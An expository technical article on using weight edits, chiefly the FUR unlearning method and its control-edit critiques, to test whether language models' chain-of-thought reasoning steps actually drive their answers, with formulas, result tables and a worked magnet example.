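# Using weight edits to test whether a model's stated reasons drive its answers

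## What does it mean for a stated reason to drive an answer?

A large language model, a neural network that generates text, can answer a question and also write out reasons for its answer. People use those reasons to decide whether to trust the answer, but the reasons may not describe how the model reached it. Weight-edit tests check for this. A researcher picks a fact that the explanation relies on, edits the model's weights (its stored parameters) to remove or change that fact, and asks the model the original question again. If the model relied on the fact, its answer should change.

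In an invented example, a model answers a multiple-choice question about which object a magnet will pick up: a copper coin, a steel paperclip, a glass marble or a rubber band. It chooses the paperclip and explains its choice in three steps.

1. Magnets attract iron.
2. Steel is mostly iron.
3. A magnet will therefore pick up the steel paperclip.

All three steps are true, and the answer is right. But the model's training text presumably contains many descriptions of magnets picking up paperclips, and an association between the two words would produce the same answer without any knowledge of what steel is made of. Reading the steps more closely will not show whether the model relied on them or on the association.

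### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

A *self-explanation* is any account a model gives of why it answered as it did. A *chain of thought* (CoT) is reasoning the model writes before its answer. The three steps above would be a chain of thought if they came before the answer, and an after-the-fact self-explanation if the model wrote them in reply to "why?". A *direct answer* is what the model gives when the prompt prevents it from writing out reasoning first, for instance by demanding the letter of an option immediately.

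An explanation can convince people without being accurate about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to humans and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, even though its highlights would not show how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is always simpler than the computation it describes, so some mismatch is certain, and the size of that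 mismatch matters in practice.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls language models' self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and cites studies in which people found them persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) illustrates the doubt about faithfulness with four frontier models from late 2025. Each model had to submit data to a validator that rejected every submission, and had to rate its own state with every action, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool whose description promised to reset its "processing state", though using the tool did not affect the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after a model used it. Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were unfaithful or accurately tracked some internal state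 that the tool's wording had changed. It is hard to distinguish these possibilities with an experiment that changes only the text.

### The written text and the knowledge behind it

In the magnet example, knowledge in the weights may produce the answer, and the same or different knowledge may produce the explanation. If the explanation comes first, it may also influence the answer, because its text is part of the input the model uses to compute the answer.

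Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested for some of these links by treating the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer as three variables and intervening on them. In the ideal case, the instruction produces the reasoning, and the reasoning alone produces the answer. In another case, the instruction causes both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer. When the researchers put random digits into GPT-3.5 Turbo's written reasoning, its accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 74% to 2%, so the answer depended on the text in that task. On additions of long numbers, the same change lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%. Bao and colleagues call this second pattern "explaining", as opposed to "reasoning", because the model writes steps to suit an answer that it already favours. The models they tested are long out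 of date, but *Correlation or Causation* (2025) extends the same causal analysis to reasoning models, with their separate thinking stage as a fourth variable.

Bao and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed within each experiment. When we also consider the knowledge stored in those weights, "the stated reason drove the answer" can mean either that the model used the written words as input or that the answer depends on the knowledge those words report, whether or not it is written down.

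A little notation helps here. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits the production of an answer into two factors, which in simplified form are

P(a | q) = Σₛ P(a | q, s) · P(s | q)

where q is the question, s a chain of written steps and a the answer. P(s | q) is the probability that the model writes those steps, P(a | q, s) is the probability of the answer once they are on the page, and the sum runs over all the chains that the model might write. One set of weights computes both factors. A researcher can therefore change s and keep the weights, or change the weights and ask for a direct answer, with no s at all.

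Suppose the researcher deletes step 2 from the magnet explanation and the model still chooses the paperclip. The composition of steel may not have mattered to the answer. But the model may also have recalled from its weights that steel is mostly iron, in which case the deletion shows only that it didn't need the written sentence. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, raise this objection against all tests that corrupt written reasoning. They add that a false sentence planted in the reasoning can pull the model away from knowledge it would otherwise have used, so a changed answer may only show that the model followed the context and reveal little about what the original answer rested on. Tests that remove words from the question have the same problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model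 may still predict a text's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been removed.

Tutek and colleagues distinguish two properties. *Contextual faithfulness* is whether the answer depends on the text of the prompt or the written reasoning, and researchers test it by changing that text. *Parametric faithfulness* is whether the answer depends on the knowledge stated in the explanation, as stored in the model's weights, and testing it requires changing the weights. Their test, FUR, unlearns one reasoning step at a time and checks whether the model's direct answer changes.

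The distinction builds on *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), which argues that text-based tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. These tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the computations that produce the answer and the explanation "may not even share parameters". A model could have learned separately to answer questions about magnets and to write explanations about iron, and its answers and explanations would still agree every time.

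The first half of that claim seems too strong for deletion tests. A model that relied on the composition of steel, and recalled it from memory once the step was deleted, would fail the test even though its explanation was faithful. The second half is harder to reject and is the main reason for editing the weights, though difficulties remain. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say it is unclear how far the parameters behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops counting as faithful. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that a parametric test reaches only knowledge that the chain of thought puts into words. If the model answered from a bare association between magnets and paperclips, unlearning the three steps would at best show that they did not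 drive the answer, and would not reveal the association.

The contextual property matters in its own right. On a long multiplication, a model may need its written intermediate results to reach an answer, so a test should establish whether the answer depends on that text. The parametric property matters most when the model could have answered without writing anything, as in the magnet example.

### Where a transformer keeps its facts

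To remove a fact from a model, a researcher needs some idea of where the model stores it. Most current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer's *weights* are the numbers set during training, which then stay the same for every input, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input.

For every token the model carries a long list of numbers, a vector, up through the stack. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward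 part, or *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. For a given token, then, the stream h after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

with a for the contribution of attention and m for that of the MLP.

The argument that MLPs store facts began with their structure. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) observed that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and that their arithmetic resembles a lookup table. An MLP contains two matrices. The rows of the first act as keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector. The rows of the second act as values, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the matching keys responded. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the passages that activated each key most. The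 annotators found a recognisable pattern for every key, including one that responded to passages about television shows.

That is suggestive, but a key that responds to television does not establish that the model stores a fact there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, supplied causal evidence. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, then ran each prompt again with noise added to the subject's name. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single mid-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring an MLP's contribution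 recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then edited a single MLP layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

More recently, *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as stored if the layer's output for the fact's key has a larger inner product with the correct value than with any other. The paper proves that an MLP with W parameters can store a number of facts proportional to W / log W, which is the best possible rate. Models that assign facts to individual neurons cannot reach it. In the paper's construction, all the facts share the same weights instead of occupying separate rows, as in a table, so each retrieval picks up some interference from the other facts. If trained models work in a similar way, removing one fact without disturbing the others will be hard.

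Attention also contributes somewhat to recall, by an amount that depends on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiment across 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models followed the familiar pattern, but in models based on Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. One of their methods for cutting off attention had little effect, and only a more forceful one, which zeroed the output of five successive layers, supported this result. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that disabling MLPs gives the strongest factual signal, while attention's is "non-negligible". MLPs remain a sensible first place to edit, but on a Qwen model an edit confined to them could miss part of its target.

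### Removing, replacing and adding

Researchers have four main ways to intervene. *Unlearning* trains a model further to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. *Model editing* makes a targeted change to the weights to replace one stored fact with another. *Ablation* removes or zeroes an internal component, direction or feature to see what depended on it. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a concept.

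The four share a counterfactual logic. An explanation that cites a fact implies that without this fact the model would have answered differently, or at least less confidently. Nobody can rerun a person's decision with one belief missing, but because a model is a file, a researcher can copy it, alter the copy and give both versions the same question. The comparison must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition of any check on an explanation. It cites earlier work on explanation methods that explain nothing about the model, since their output stays the same even when someone randomises its weights.

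A comparison can test either necessity or sufficiency. A piece of knowledge is *necessary* for an answer if the model would not give that answer without it. It is *sufficient* if its presence is enough to produce the answer when other support is missing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar, older pair of measures for explanations that highlight words in the input. One removes the highlighted words, and the other removes all the other words.

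Unlearning and ablation mostly test necessity. A researcher removes "steel is mostly iron" and checks whether the model still answers "paperclip". The restoration runs of Meng and colleagues are closer to tests of sufficiency, because they checked whether one clean state could bring back the answer despite the noise. Steering can test sufficiency too, by strengthening a concept to see whether the answer follows. Model editing partly tests both, and it allows a more specific prediction. If a researcher replaces "magnets attract iron" with "magnets attract copper", and the three steps were a faithful account, the answer should change to the copper coin. A change to the rubber band would suggest that the edit had merely disrupted the model.

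A reason can also be sufficient for a particular answer without being necessary. Suppose the weights hold both the facts about iron and the habit of pairing magnets with paperclips, and either would be enough for the model to select the paperclip. Removing the facts about iron then wouldn't change the answer, even if the model had been using them.

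## How does unlearning a reasoning step test the explanation?

Tutek and colleagues present FUR as one instance of a more general two-stage procedure. First, a researcher asks a model for its reasoning on a question, uses that reasoning to decide what to change in the weights, makes the change, and checks that it affected the target and little else. Then the researcher asks both the original and the edited model the question and compares their answers. The models can answer directly or reason first, in which case the researcher also compares their reasoning. The more faithful the explanation was, the more the two models should differ.

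Researchers can choose which kind of edit to use and which kind of explanation to test, so they could also apply the procedure to explanations that a model gives after its answer. The checks are necessary because without them a changed answer could come from anything the edit disturbed.

FUR compares the model's direct answers before and after unlearning. The reasoning chain determines what to unlearn but is left out of the prompt, because otherwise the edited model could read the unlearned fact there. FUR can therefore score only questions on which the direct answer and the answer after reasoning agree, since differing answers may be based on different reasons.

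### From a sentence to an edited model

The test begins with a prompt that tells the model to think step by step. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each question yields a single chain of reasoning. A second prompt supplies this chain and asks for the most likely answer. A third omits the chain and ends with an opening bracket, which makes the model likely to continue with the letter of an option. Tutek and colleagues take the probability of each letter and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

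Software then splits the chain into sentences and labels each word's part of speech. Only nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers become targets for unlearning. The aim was to remove only the knowledge in one step, but in early trials without this restriction, the edited models often lost the ability to write out reasoning at all. The method also skips sentences with fewer than two target tokens, most of which are stray list numbers such as "1." and "2."

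For each remaining step, the researchers train a fresh copy of the original model to make the target words less likely in their original position, after the question, the answer options and the earlier steps. The training lasts for five updates and changes only the second matrix of each MLP, the one whose rows Geva and colleagues described as values. The edited copy then gives its direct answer.

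Each reasoning step needs its own edited copy of the model. Llama-3.2-3B generated about seven steps per chain, so 230 questions require some 1,600 edited copies. Unlearning for one model and one dataset took about two and a half hours on one or two graphics processors. Evaluating every copy after every update, as the researchers did for their analysis, raised that to nearly 18 hours.

ROME and MEMIT, two methods from Meng and colleagues that rewrite a stored fact directly, were also tested. Both need the fact in a structured format, which free-form reasoning rarely has, and both worked poorly with paraphrases.

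### Making a sentence less likely without wrecking the model

Ordinary training raises the probability of the words in a text. The simplest way to unlearn a text is to reverse this process, which is called gradient ascent. Each update moves the weights in the direction that most reduces log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, the word to forget, in the context x.

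Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget biographies of fictitious authors. The model's general performance soon fell to zero. When they asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, a model trained with gradient ascent answered "narr narr narr", even though its training included a term meant to preserve other knowledge. They attribute the collapse to the size of the updates, which does not shrink once the model has forgotten the target.

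Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. NPO keeps only the rejected ones. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L(NPO) = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + r^β) ], with r = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the original model, which stays frozen, β is a positive constant and E is the average over all the words to forget. The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the word becomes less likely. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient, which determines each update:

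∇L(NPO) = E[ W · ∇log π(y | x) ], with W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent has the same formula without the weight W. At the start, r and W are both 1, so the two methods match. As the word becomes less likely, r^β and W shrink towards zero, so a word the model has already forgotten hardly changes the model's weights any further. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves a model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. On the geology question, their NPO-trained model gave a wrong name in a fluent sentence. FUR needs this kind of result because a model that produces gibberish also changes its answers.

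How quickly W fades depends on β, which FUR sets to 0.1. At that setting, a word whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value still has a weight of 0.77, compared with 0.02 if β were 1. Over five updates, NPO as used in FUR therefore stays fairly close to gradient ascent. I think small learning rates and the early stop probably provide more of the protection than the fading gradient does.

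The loss has a second part, which holds the model in place elsewhere:

K = E[ D( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The average is over the content words in four reasoning steps, which the researchers draw at random from the chains for other questions in the same dataset. FUR minimises L(NPO) + K, weighting both terms equally, and Sun and colleagues kept this objective in their own implementation of the test.

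Before the first update, the edited model is identical to the original, so K is at its minimum and doesn't affect the update. W is also 1 at that point, so the first update follows the plain gradient-ascent direction, with neither safeguard active. This matters for an example from Tutek and colleagues, in which a single update to Llama-3-8B moved all the probability from its original answer to two other options.

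### Measuring the edit and its effect

Two measurements check each edit. *Efficacy* is how far the edit lowered the probability of the text it targeted. For a step s made up of tokens t₁ to t_T, Tutek and colleagues define

p(s) = (1/T) · Πⱼ p(tⱼ | question, earlier steps, earlier tokens of s)

E = (p(s) − p\*(s)) / p(s)

where Π is a product over the tokens and the asterisk marks the edited model. They describe p(s) as normalised for length, but the factor 1/T appears in every term of E and cancels. As printed, efficacy is the relative drop in the probability of the whole sentence, whatever its length. The usual way to normalise is to take the T-th root of the product, which gives a typical probability per token and does not cancel. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, worked mostly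 from the original code and print the same formula, so the published definitions do not settle which quantity the reported percentages measure. The two can differ a great deal, as the worked example below shows.

An efficacy of 1 would mean that the model could no longer write the sentence, and an edit that strong would probably harm the model's fluency. The researchers wanted to make the reasoning step less likely while leaving the model able to write it.

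*Specificity* is the share of answers to unrelated questions that the edit left unchanged. FUR measures it on 20 other questions from the same dataset:

S = (1/20) · Σₖ 1[yₖ = yₖ\*]

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer to question k stayed the same and 0 if it changed. Some of these questions may depend on the very fact that the edit removed, and then even a perfectly precise edit lowers the score. Tutek and colleagues noticed this with questions about sports, which share much of their background knowledge.

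They used the two measurements to choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For each model and dataset pair, they tried several rates on 30 questions and kept the one with the highest efficacy, provided that specificity rounded to at least 95%, which allows about one changed answer in 20. They did not consider how often the target answers changed, although this depends largely on the learning rate. For Llama-3-8B on science questions, the share of chains with a changed answer was 7% at the lowest learning rate, 47% at the chosen one and 70% at the highest, where specificity had fallen to 81%.

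Two scores then describe the effect on the original question. If y is the original direct answer and yᵢ\* the answer after unlearning step i, the hard score for a chain is

ff-hard = 1 if yᵢ\* ≠ y for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

According to Mitsuhashi and colleagues, a change after any of the five updates is enough. A chain of seven steps thus has 35 chances to count as faithful. The soft score belongs to a single step and measures how much probability the original answer lost:

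ff-soft(i) = p(y) − pᵢ\*(y)

Tutek and colleagues say the measure ranges from 0 to 1, but it can also be negative, because unlearning a step sometimes makes the original answer more likely.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds a score between these two called ff-cont, which is the fraction of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. Unlike ff-hard, it distinguishes a chain with one influential step from a chain in which every step matters.

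### A worked example

This example uses the magnet question again, with invented numbers throughout. The original model's direct answer is the paperclip, with a probability of 0.70. The copper coin has 0.15, the rubber band 0.10 and the glass marble 0.05.

Step 2 is "Steel is mostly iron", and its targets are "steel" and "iron". Before the edit, the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, whose product is 0.144. After five updates, the probability of "steel" has fallen to 0.4 and that of "iron" to 0.5, while the other two are unchanged, so the product is 0.072. The printed formula gives an efficacy of 50%. Taking the fourth root of each product instead of multiplying it by 1/T gives 16%, and the gap between the two results widens as sentences get longer.

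The researcher repeats this for the other two steps and collects the results:

| Step unlearned | Efficacy (as printed) | Specificity | Probability of paperclip | ff-soft | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Magnets attract iron | 45% | 20 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | paperclip |
| 2. Steel is mostly iron | 50% | 19 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | copper coin |
| 3. A magnet will pick up the paperclip | 40% | 20 of 20 | 0.75 | −0.05 | paperclip |

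Unlearning one step changed the answer, so ff-hard is 1 and the chain counts as faithful. The value of ff-cont is one third. On this evidence, the composition of steel mattered to the answer, and unlearning either of the chain's other two sentences alone made little difference.

The hard score also depends on how much more probable the model's original answer was than the alternatives before unlearning. If the paperclip had started at 0.98, it would still have been in first place after losing 0.35. If it had started at 0.40 with the coin at 0.38, the small loss from unlearning step 1 could have changed the answer.

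### How often the answers changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, all small and old by current standards. They used up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA contain school-level science questions. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The fourth dataset tests understanding of sports. The averages for the edits cover about 230 reasoning chains per dataset.

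Average efficacy ranged from 19%, for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, to 72%, for Mistral on OpenbookQA. Average specificity was always at least 94.8%. To check for broader damage, the researchers tested edited models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Testing every edit would have taken too much compute, so they sampled ten chains for each pairing of model and dataset and tested one edited copy for each step in those chains. No average score changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. This rules out widespread damage as the typical result, though a few copies could have been badly damaged without changing the average much.

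The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the intervention changed the answer. Each cell below gives the rate per chain, then the rate per step.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% / 20% | 44% / 19% | 29% / 13% | 31% / 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% / 24% | 69% / 30% | 65% / 26% | 71% / 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% / 23% | 60% / 32% | 45% / 21% | 48% / 22% |
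| Phi-3-mini | 39% / 16% | 46% / 21% | 54% / 25% | 22% / 8% |

The flip rates per chain range from 22% to 71%, and in 12 of the 16 pairings they exceed the rates the same team found by planting a mistake in the written reasoning. An appendix adds a fifth dataset, TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. In the 30-question trials, 47% to 83% of its chains flipped at the learning rates that met the specificity requirement. The team also tried low-rank adaptation, a lighter form of training that adds a small correction to a matrix and leaves the original numbers unchanged. Trials with two Llama models gave comparable flip rates.

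Part of the gap between the models comes from chain length. Llama-3.2-3B wrote about seven or eight steps where Llama-3-8B wrote about four, so the smaller model had nearly twice as many chances to flip under ff-hard. Length does not explain the whole gap, because Phi-3 also wrote long chains but flipped less often, and the smaller Llama model also had higher flip rates per step.

The answer changes are also concentrated in certain chains. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B averaged 4.4 steps per chain, and unlearning a step changed its answer 20% of the time. If those changes had been spread randomly across steps, about 62% of chains would have contained at least one, but only 40% did. Every other model-dataset pair in the table also falls short of the figure expected by chance. Neighbouring steps may express overlapping knowledge, so that unlearning any of them removes the same support. Alternatively,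 the model's preference for some answers may have been so weak that almost any edit would have changed them. The rate of answer changes alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The step that caused the flip also matters. In one chain that Tutek and colleagues analyse with ff-soft, unlearning either of two background facts lowered the probability of the original answer, as did unlearning the step that stated the answer. Unlearning a third background fact raised it. The effect of the answer-stating step is the least informative, because FUR trains the model against the step's words in the context of the question. When those words name the answer, the edit also makes that answer less likely. A model that had chosen the paperclip by association alone might well flip when it unlearned "a magnet will therefore pick up the steel paperclip". Mitsuhashi and colleagues show a similar case,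 in which the question is which object refracts light and the step that flips the answer names eyeglasses as a great example. That step mostly restates the answer, so a researcher learns little from the flip about the reasons that came before it, although Mitsuhashi and colleagues consider the flip sensible because the step contains the key knowledge. A stricter version of FUR would leave such steps out or report them separately.

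### Whether the reasoning changed too

An edit might change which letter the model picks without changing the rest of its reasoning. To check for this, the researchers had the edited models reason again. They selected cases in which the edited model's direct answer and its answer after reasoning had both changed to the same new option, then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether the old and new reasoning chains supported different answers. By this classification, they did in 67% to 94% of the selected cases, depending on the model and dataset.

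Tutek and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unlearned step had been faithful reasoning. It is evidence that the edit did more than change which letter the model chooses after a direct prompt, but it is weaker evidence about the original reasoning. In every selected case, the model gave a new answer after writing its new chain, so it is to be expected that the chain supports that answer. A model that was only "explaining", in Bao and colleagues' sense, would switch answers for whatever reason and then argue for the new one.

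### What people made of the influential steps

FUR measures each step's influence with a score called ff-soft, and the researchers tested whether people would pick out the same steps. Fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with language processing, rated 100 steps written by the two Llama models for ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA questions. Each volunteer saw the question, the model's answer and the full chain with one step highlighted, and rated how well that step supported the answer from 1 to 5. The correlation between these ratings and ff-soft was 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

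A step's apparent support for an answer is at best a weak guide to its measured influence. With 100 items, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.05 to 0.34, so the data do not establish that there is any relationship. Nor does the correlation support the paper's further conclusion that people do not find the influential steps plausible. It would also be close to zero if the volunteers had rated nearly every step as supportive, whether or not the step was influential.

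The design probably weakened the correlation as well. Only one person rated each step, so agreement between raters can't be measured, and noise in the ratings pulls a correlation towards zero. The sample also left out steps that had little effect when unlearned, which might have been the most useful comparison. Unlearning lowered the original answer's probability by more than 50 percentage points for 60 of the 100 steps and by 25 to 50 points for another 20. It raised the probability by at least 25 points for the remaining 20.

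Support also differs from plausibility as Jacovi and Goldberg used the word. The volunteers judged what one sentence contributed to an argument, not whether the whole explanation convinced them. A reader could find the magnet explanation entirely convincing and still give "magnets attract iron" a middling rating, because that sentence alone does not favour the paperclip over the coin.

### Why the score is a lower bound

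When none of the unlearned steps flips the answer, Tutek and colleagues see three possible reasons. The unlearning may have missed where the model keeps the relevant knowledge, the model may have had several valid routes to the answer and needed only one, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. They therefore do not read a score of 0 as proof of unfaithfulness. They do treat a flip as good evidence of faithfulness, so the flip rate is a lower bound on the share of faithful chains. For Mistral on StrategyQA, at least 48% of the chains were faithful, and the other 52% remain undecided.

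Later work sometimes drops this asymmetry. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) restates the criterion so that a step is faithful "if and only if" unlearning it changes the direct answer. Under that definition, a step counts as unfaithful whenever the answer stays the same, even if the unlearning method failed. Treating a low ff-cont score as low faithfulness creates a similar problem, because a chain of eight accurate steps whose answer depends on one decisive fact would score only 0.125.

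The ff-hard score also bounds only a modest kind of faithfulness, the share of chains containing at least one step that the direct answer depended on. A whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one step flips the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, 71% of chains passed, although unlearning flipped the answer for only 27% of steps. A chain could pass and still misdescribe most of how the model reached its answer.

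Even this modest bound holds only if each flip results from a valid intervention, an assumption Tutek and colleagues state in a parenthesis. Flips caused by side effects of the editing are not evidence of faithful chains and must be subtracted. In a hypothetical sample of 100 chains with 45 flips, 20 flips from side effects would lower the bound from 45 to 25. Efficacy, specificity and MMLU scores help to show that an edit reached its target and spared most other answers, but they do not estimate how many flips are side effects. That estimate requires knowing how often an answer flips when researchers unlearn something irrelevant to it. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran such control edits and found a rate well above zero.

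## Did the answer change because the reason was removed or because the model was damaged?

Many facts share the same weights, so an edit aimed at one fact can disturb others. In the magnet example, a model might switch from the paperclip to the copper coin because it no longer knows what steel is made of, or because the edit disrupted how it handles questions of this kind. Such side effects, or *collateral damage*, are the main reason to doubt a positive result from FUR, which counts any flip as evidence of faithfulness.

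### Unlearning the wrong sentence on purpose

Mitsuhashi and colleagues suspected that the training might disrupt the weights enough to change an answer regardless of what the unlearned sentence was about. They also suspected that it might weaken the model's ability to process the words in a step without removing the step's claim. They tested for each side effect with a *control edit*, which is the same kind of edit applied to irrelevant or scrambled content.

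Their irrelevant-step control replaces the target step with a sentence from the reasoning chains in the same dataset, chosen to be similar in length and to share as few content words with the target as possible. Their word-shuffle control puts the step's own words in random order, which destroys the claim but keeps the vocabulary. In both cases they ran the usual unlearning procedure on the substitute.

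In their refraction example, the model chose eyeglasses, and unlearning the step that names them changed the answer. The researchers then replaced that step with an unrelated sentence: "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally." Unlearning this sentence also changed the answer. Since slow decomposition is not a plausible reason for choosing eyeglasses, the first change is weak evidence that the model relied on the step about eyeglasses.

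To correct for such cases, Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract one flip rate from another:

Δ(control) = FF − FF(control)

FF is FUR's flip rate per chain, and FF(control) is the same rate when a substitute replaces every real step. The test used three Llama models. Each cell below gives the percentages of chains that flipped after edits to real, irrelevant and shuffled steps, in that order.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA | Average |
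|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 68.2 / 36.4 / 56.6 | 69.6 / 41.7 / 51.8 | 63.1 / 62.5 / 50.0 | 69.4 / 41.6 / 45.7 | 67.6 / 45.6 / 51.0 |
| 8B | 40.6 / 22.3 / 27.4 | 43.1 / 23.9 / 28.9 | 26.9 / 17.0 / 19.3 | 34.4 / 25.3 / 23.1 | 36.3 / 22.1 / 24.7 |
| 70B | 14.2 / 13.8 / 12.8 | 25.0 / 17.8 / 16.0 | 26.8 / 22.2 / 23.2 | 25.0 / 29.7 / 29.7 | 22.8 / 20.9 / 20.4 |

For the 8B model, irrelevant edits flipped about 60% as many chains as real edits, a difference of 14.2 percentage points. The difference was 22.0 points for the 3B model and only 1.9 for the 70B model. On StrategyQA, irrelevant edits to the 70B model flipped more chains than real edits did.

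The controls passed the standard checks. Irrelevant edits lowered the probability of the original step only 11% as much as real edits did, and specificity was mostly above 95%. But even the irrelevant edits changed how the models reasoned about the question. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that equals 1 for identical texts, to compare each model's chains before and after editing. The 8B model averaged 0.35 after real edits and 0.48 after irrelevant ones. An unedited copy that always picks the most probable word would reproduce its own chain and score 1.

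### How much to subtract

The differences for the two smaller models are too large to be sampling noise. If the samples were about as large as those of Tutek and colleagues, who scored roughly 750 chains for the 8B model, each average difference would have a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so the 70B model's 1.9-point difference could be noise.

Whether the subtraction measures the right thing is less certain, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues themselves call this debatable. One problem is that it treats the effects of damage and removal as additive. Suppose instead that damage would flip a given chain with probability d, that removing the knowledge would flip it with probability r, and that the two are independent. A real edit then flips the chain with probability

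FF = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r)

which gives

r = (FF − d) / (1 − d)

If we use the irrelevant-step rate for d, r is 18% for the 8B model and 40% for the 3B model. Plain subtraction gives 14% and 22% because it excludes from r every chain that damage alone would also have flipped. If damage and removal tend to flip the same weakly held answers, r could be even higher. The published rates don't show whether they do. It would help to count how many chains flipped only after the real edits, only after the control edits, or after both.

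This reasoning assumes that control edits do as much damage as real ones, but they may do more or less. Mitsuhashi and colleagues matched sentences for length, but they note that some sentences may change the weights more than others. A sentence about decomposition is very improbable in the middle of a chain about refraction, and the gradient of a word's log-probability tends to be larger when the word is improbable. The control edits may therefore have changed the weights more than the real ones, in which case the subtraction removes too much.

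The word-shuffle control is harder to interpret because a model can often guess the original sentence from its shuffled words. Unlearning "iron mostly steel is" could remove some of the knowledge that steel is mostly iron, so if the answer then flips, it may be partly because the reason was removed. This control is better suited to showing how much the result depends on what a step claims, beyond the words it uses. For the 3B model on ARC-Challenge, unlearning shuffled steps flipped 56.6% of chains and unlearning irrelevant steps flipped 36.4%, so the words alone appear to matter a good deal in that case.

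On the sports questions, irrelevant edits to the 3B model flipped almost exactly as many chains as real edits, probably because the model was guessing. In the original study, Tutek and colleagues reported that Llama-3.2-3B got 50% of these questions right when answering directly, which is chance level for questions with two possible answers. The 8B model got 82%. A model that is guessing barely prefers one answer to the other, so almost any edit could flip it. A study could avoid this by leaving out questions on which the original model has only a weak preference.

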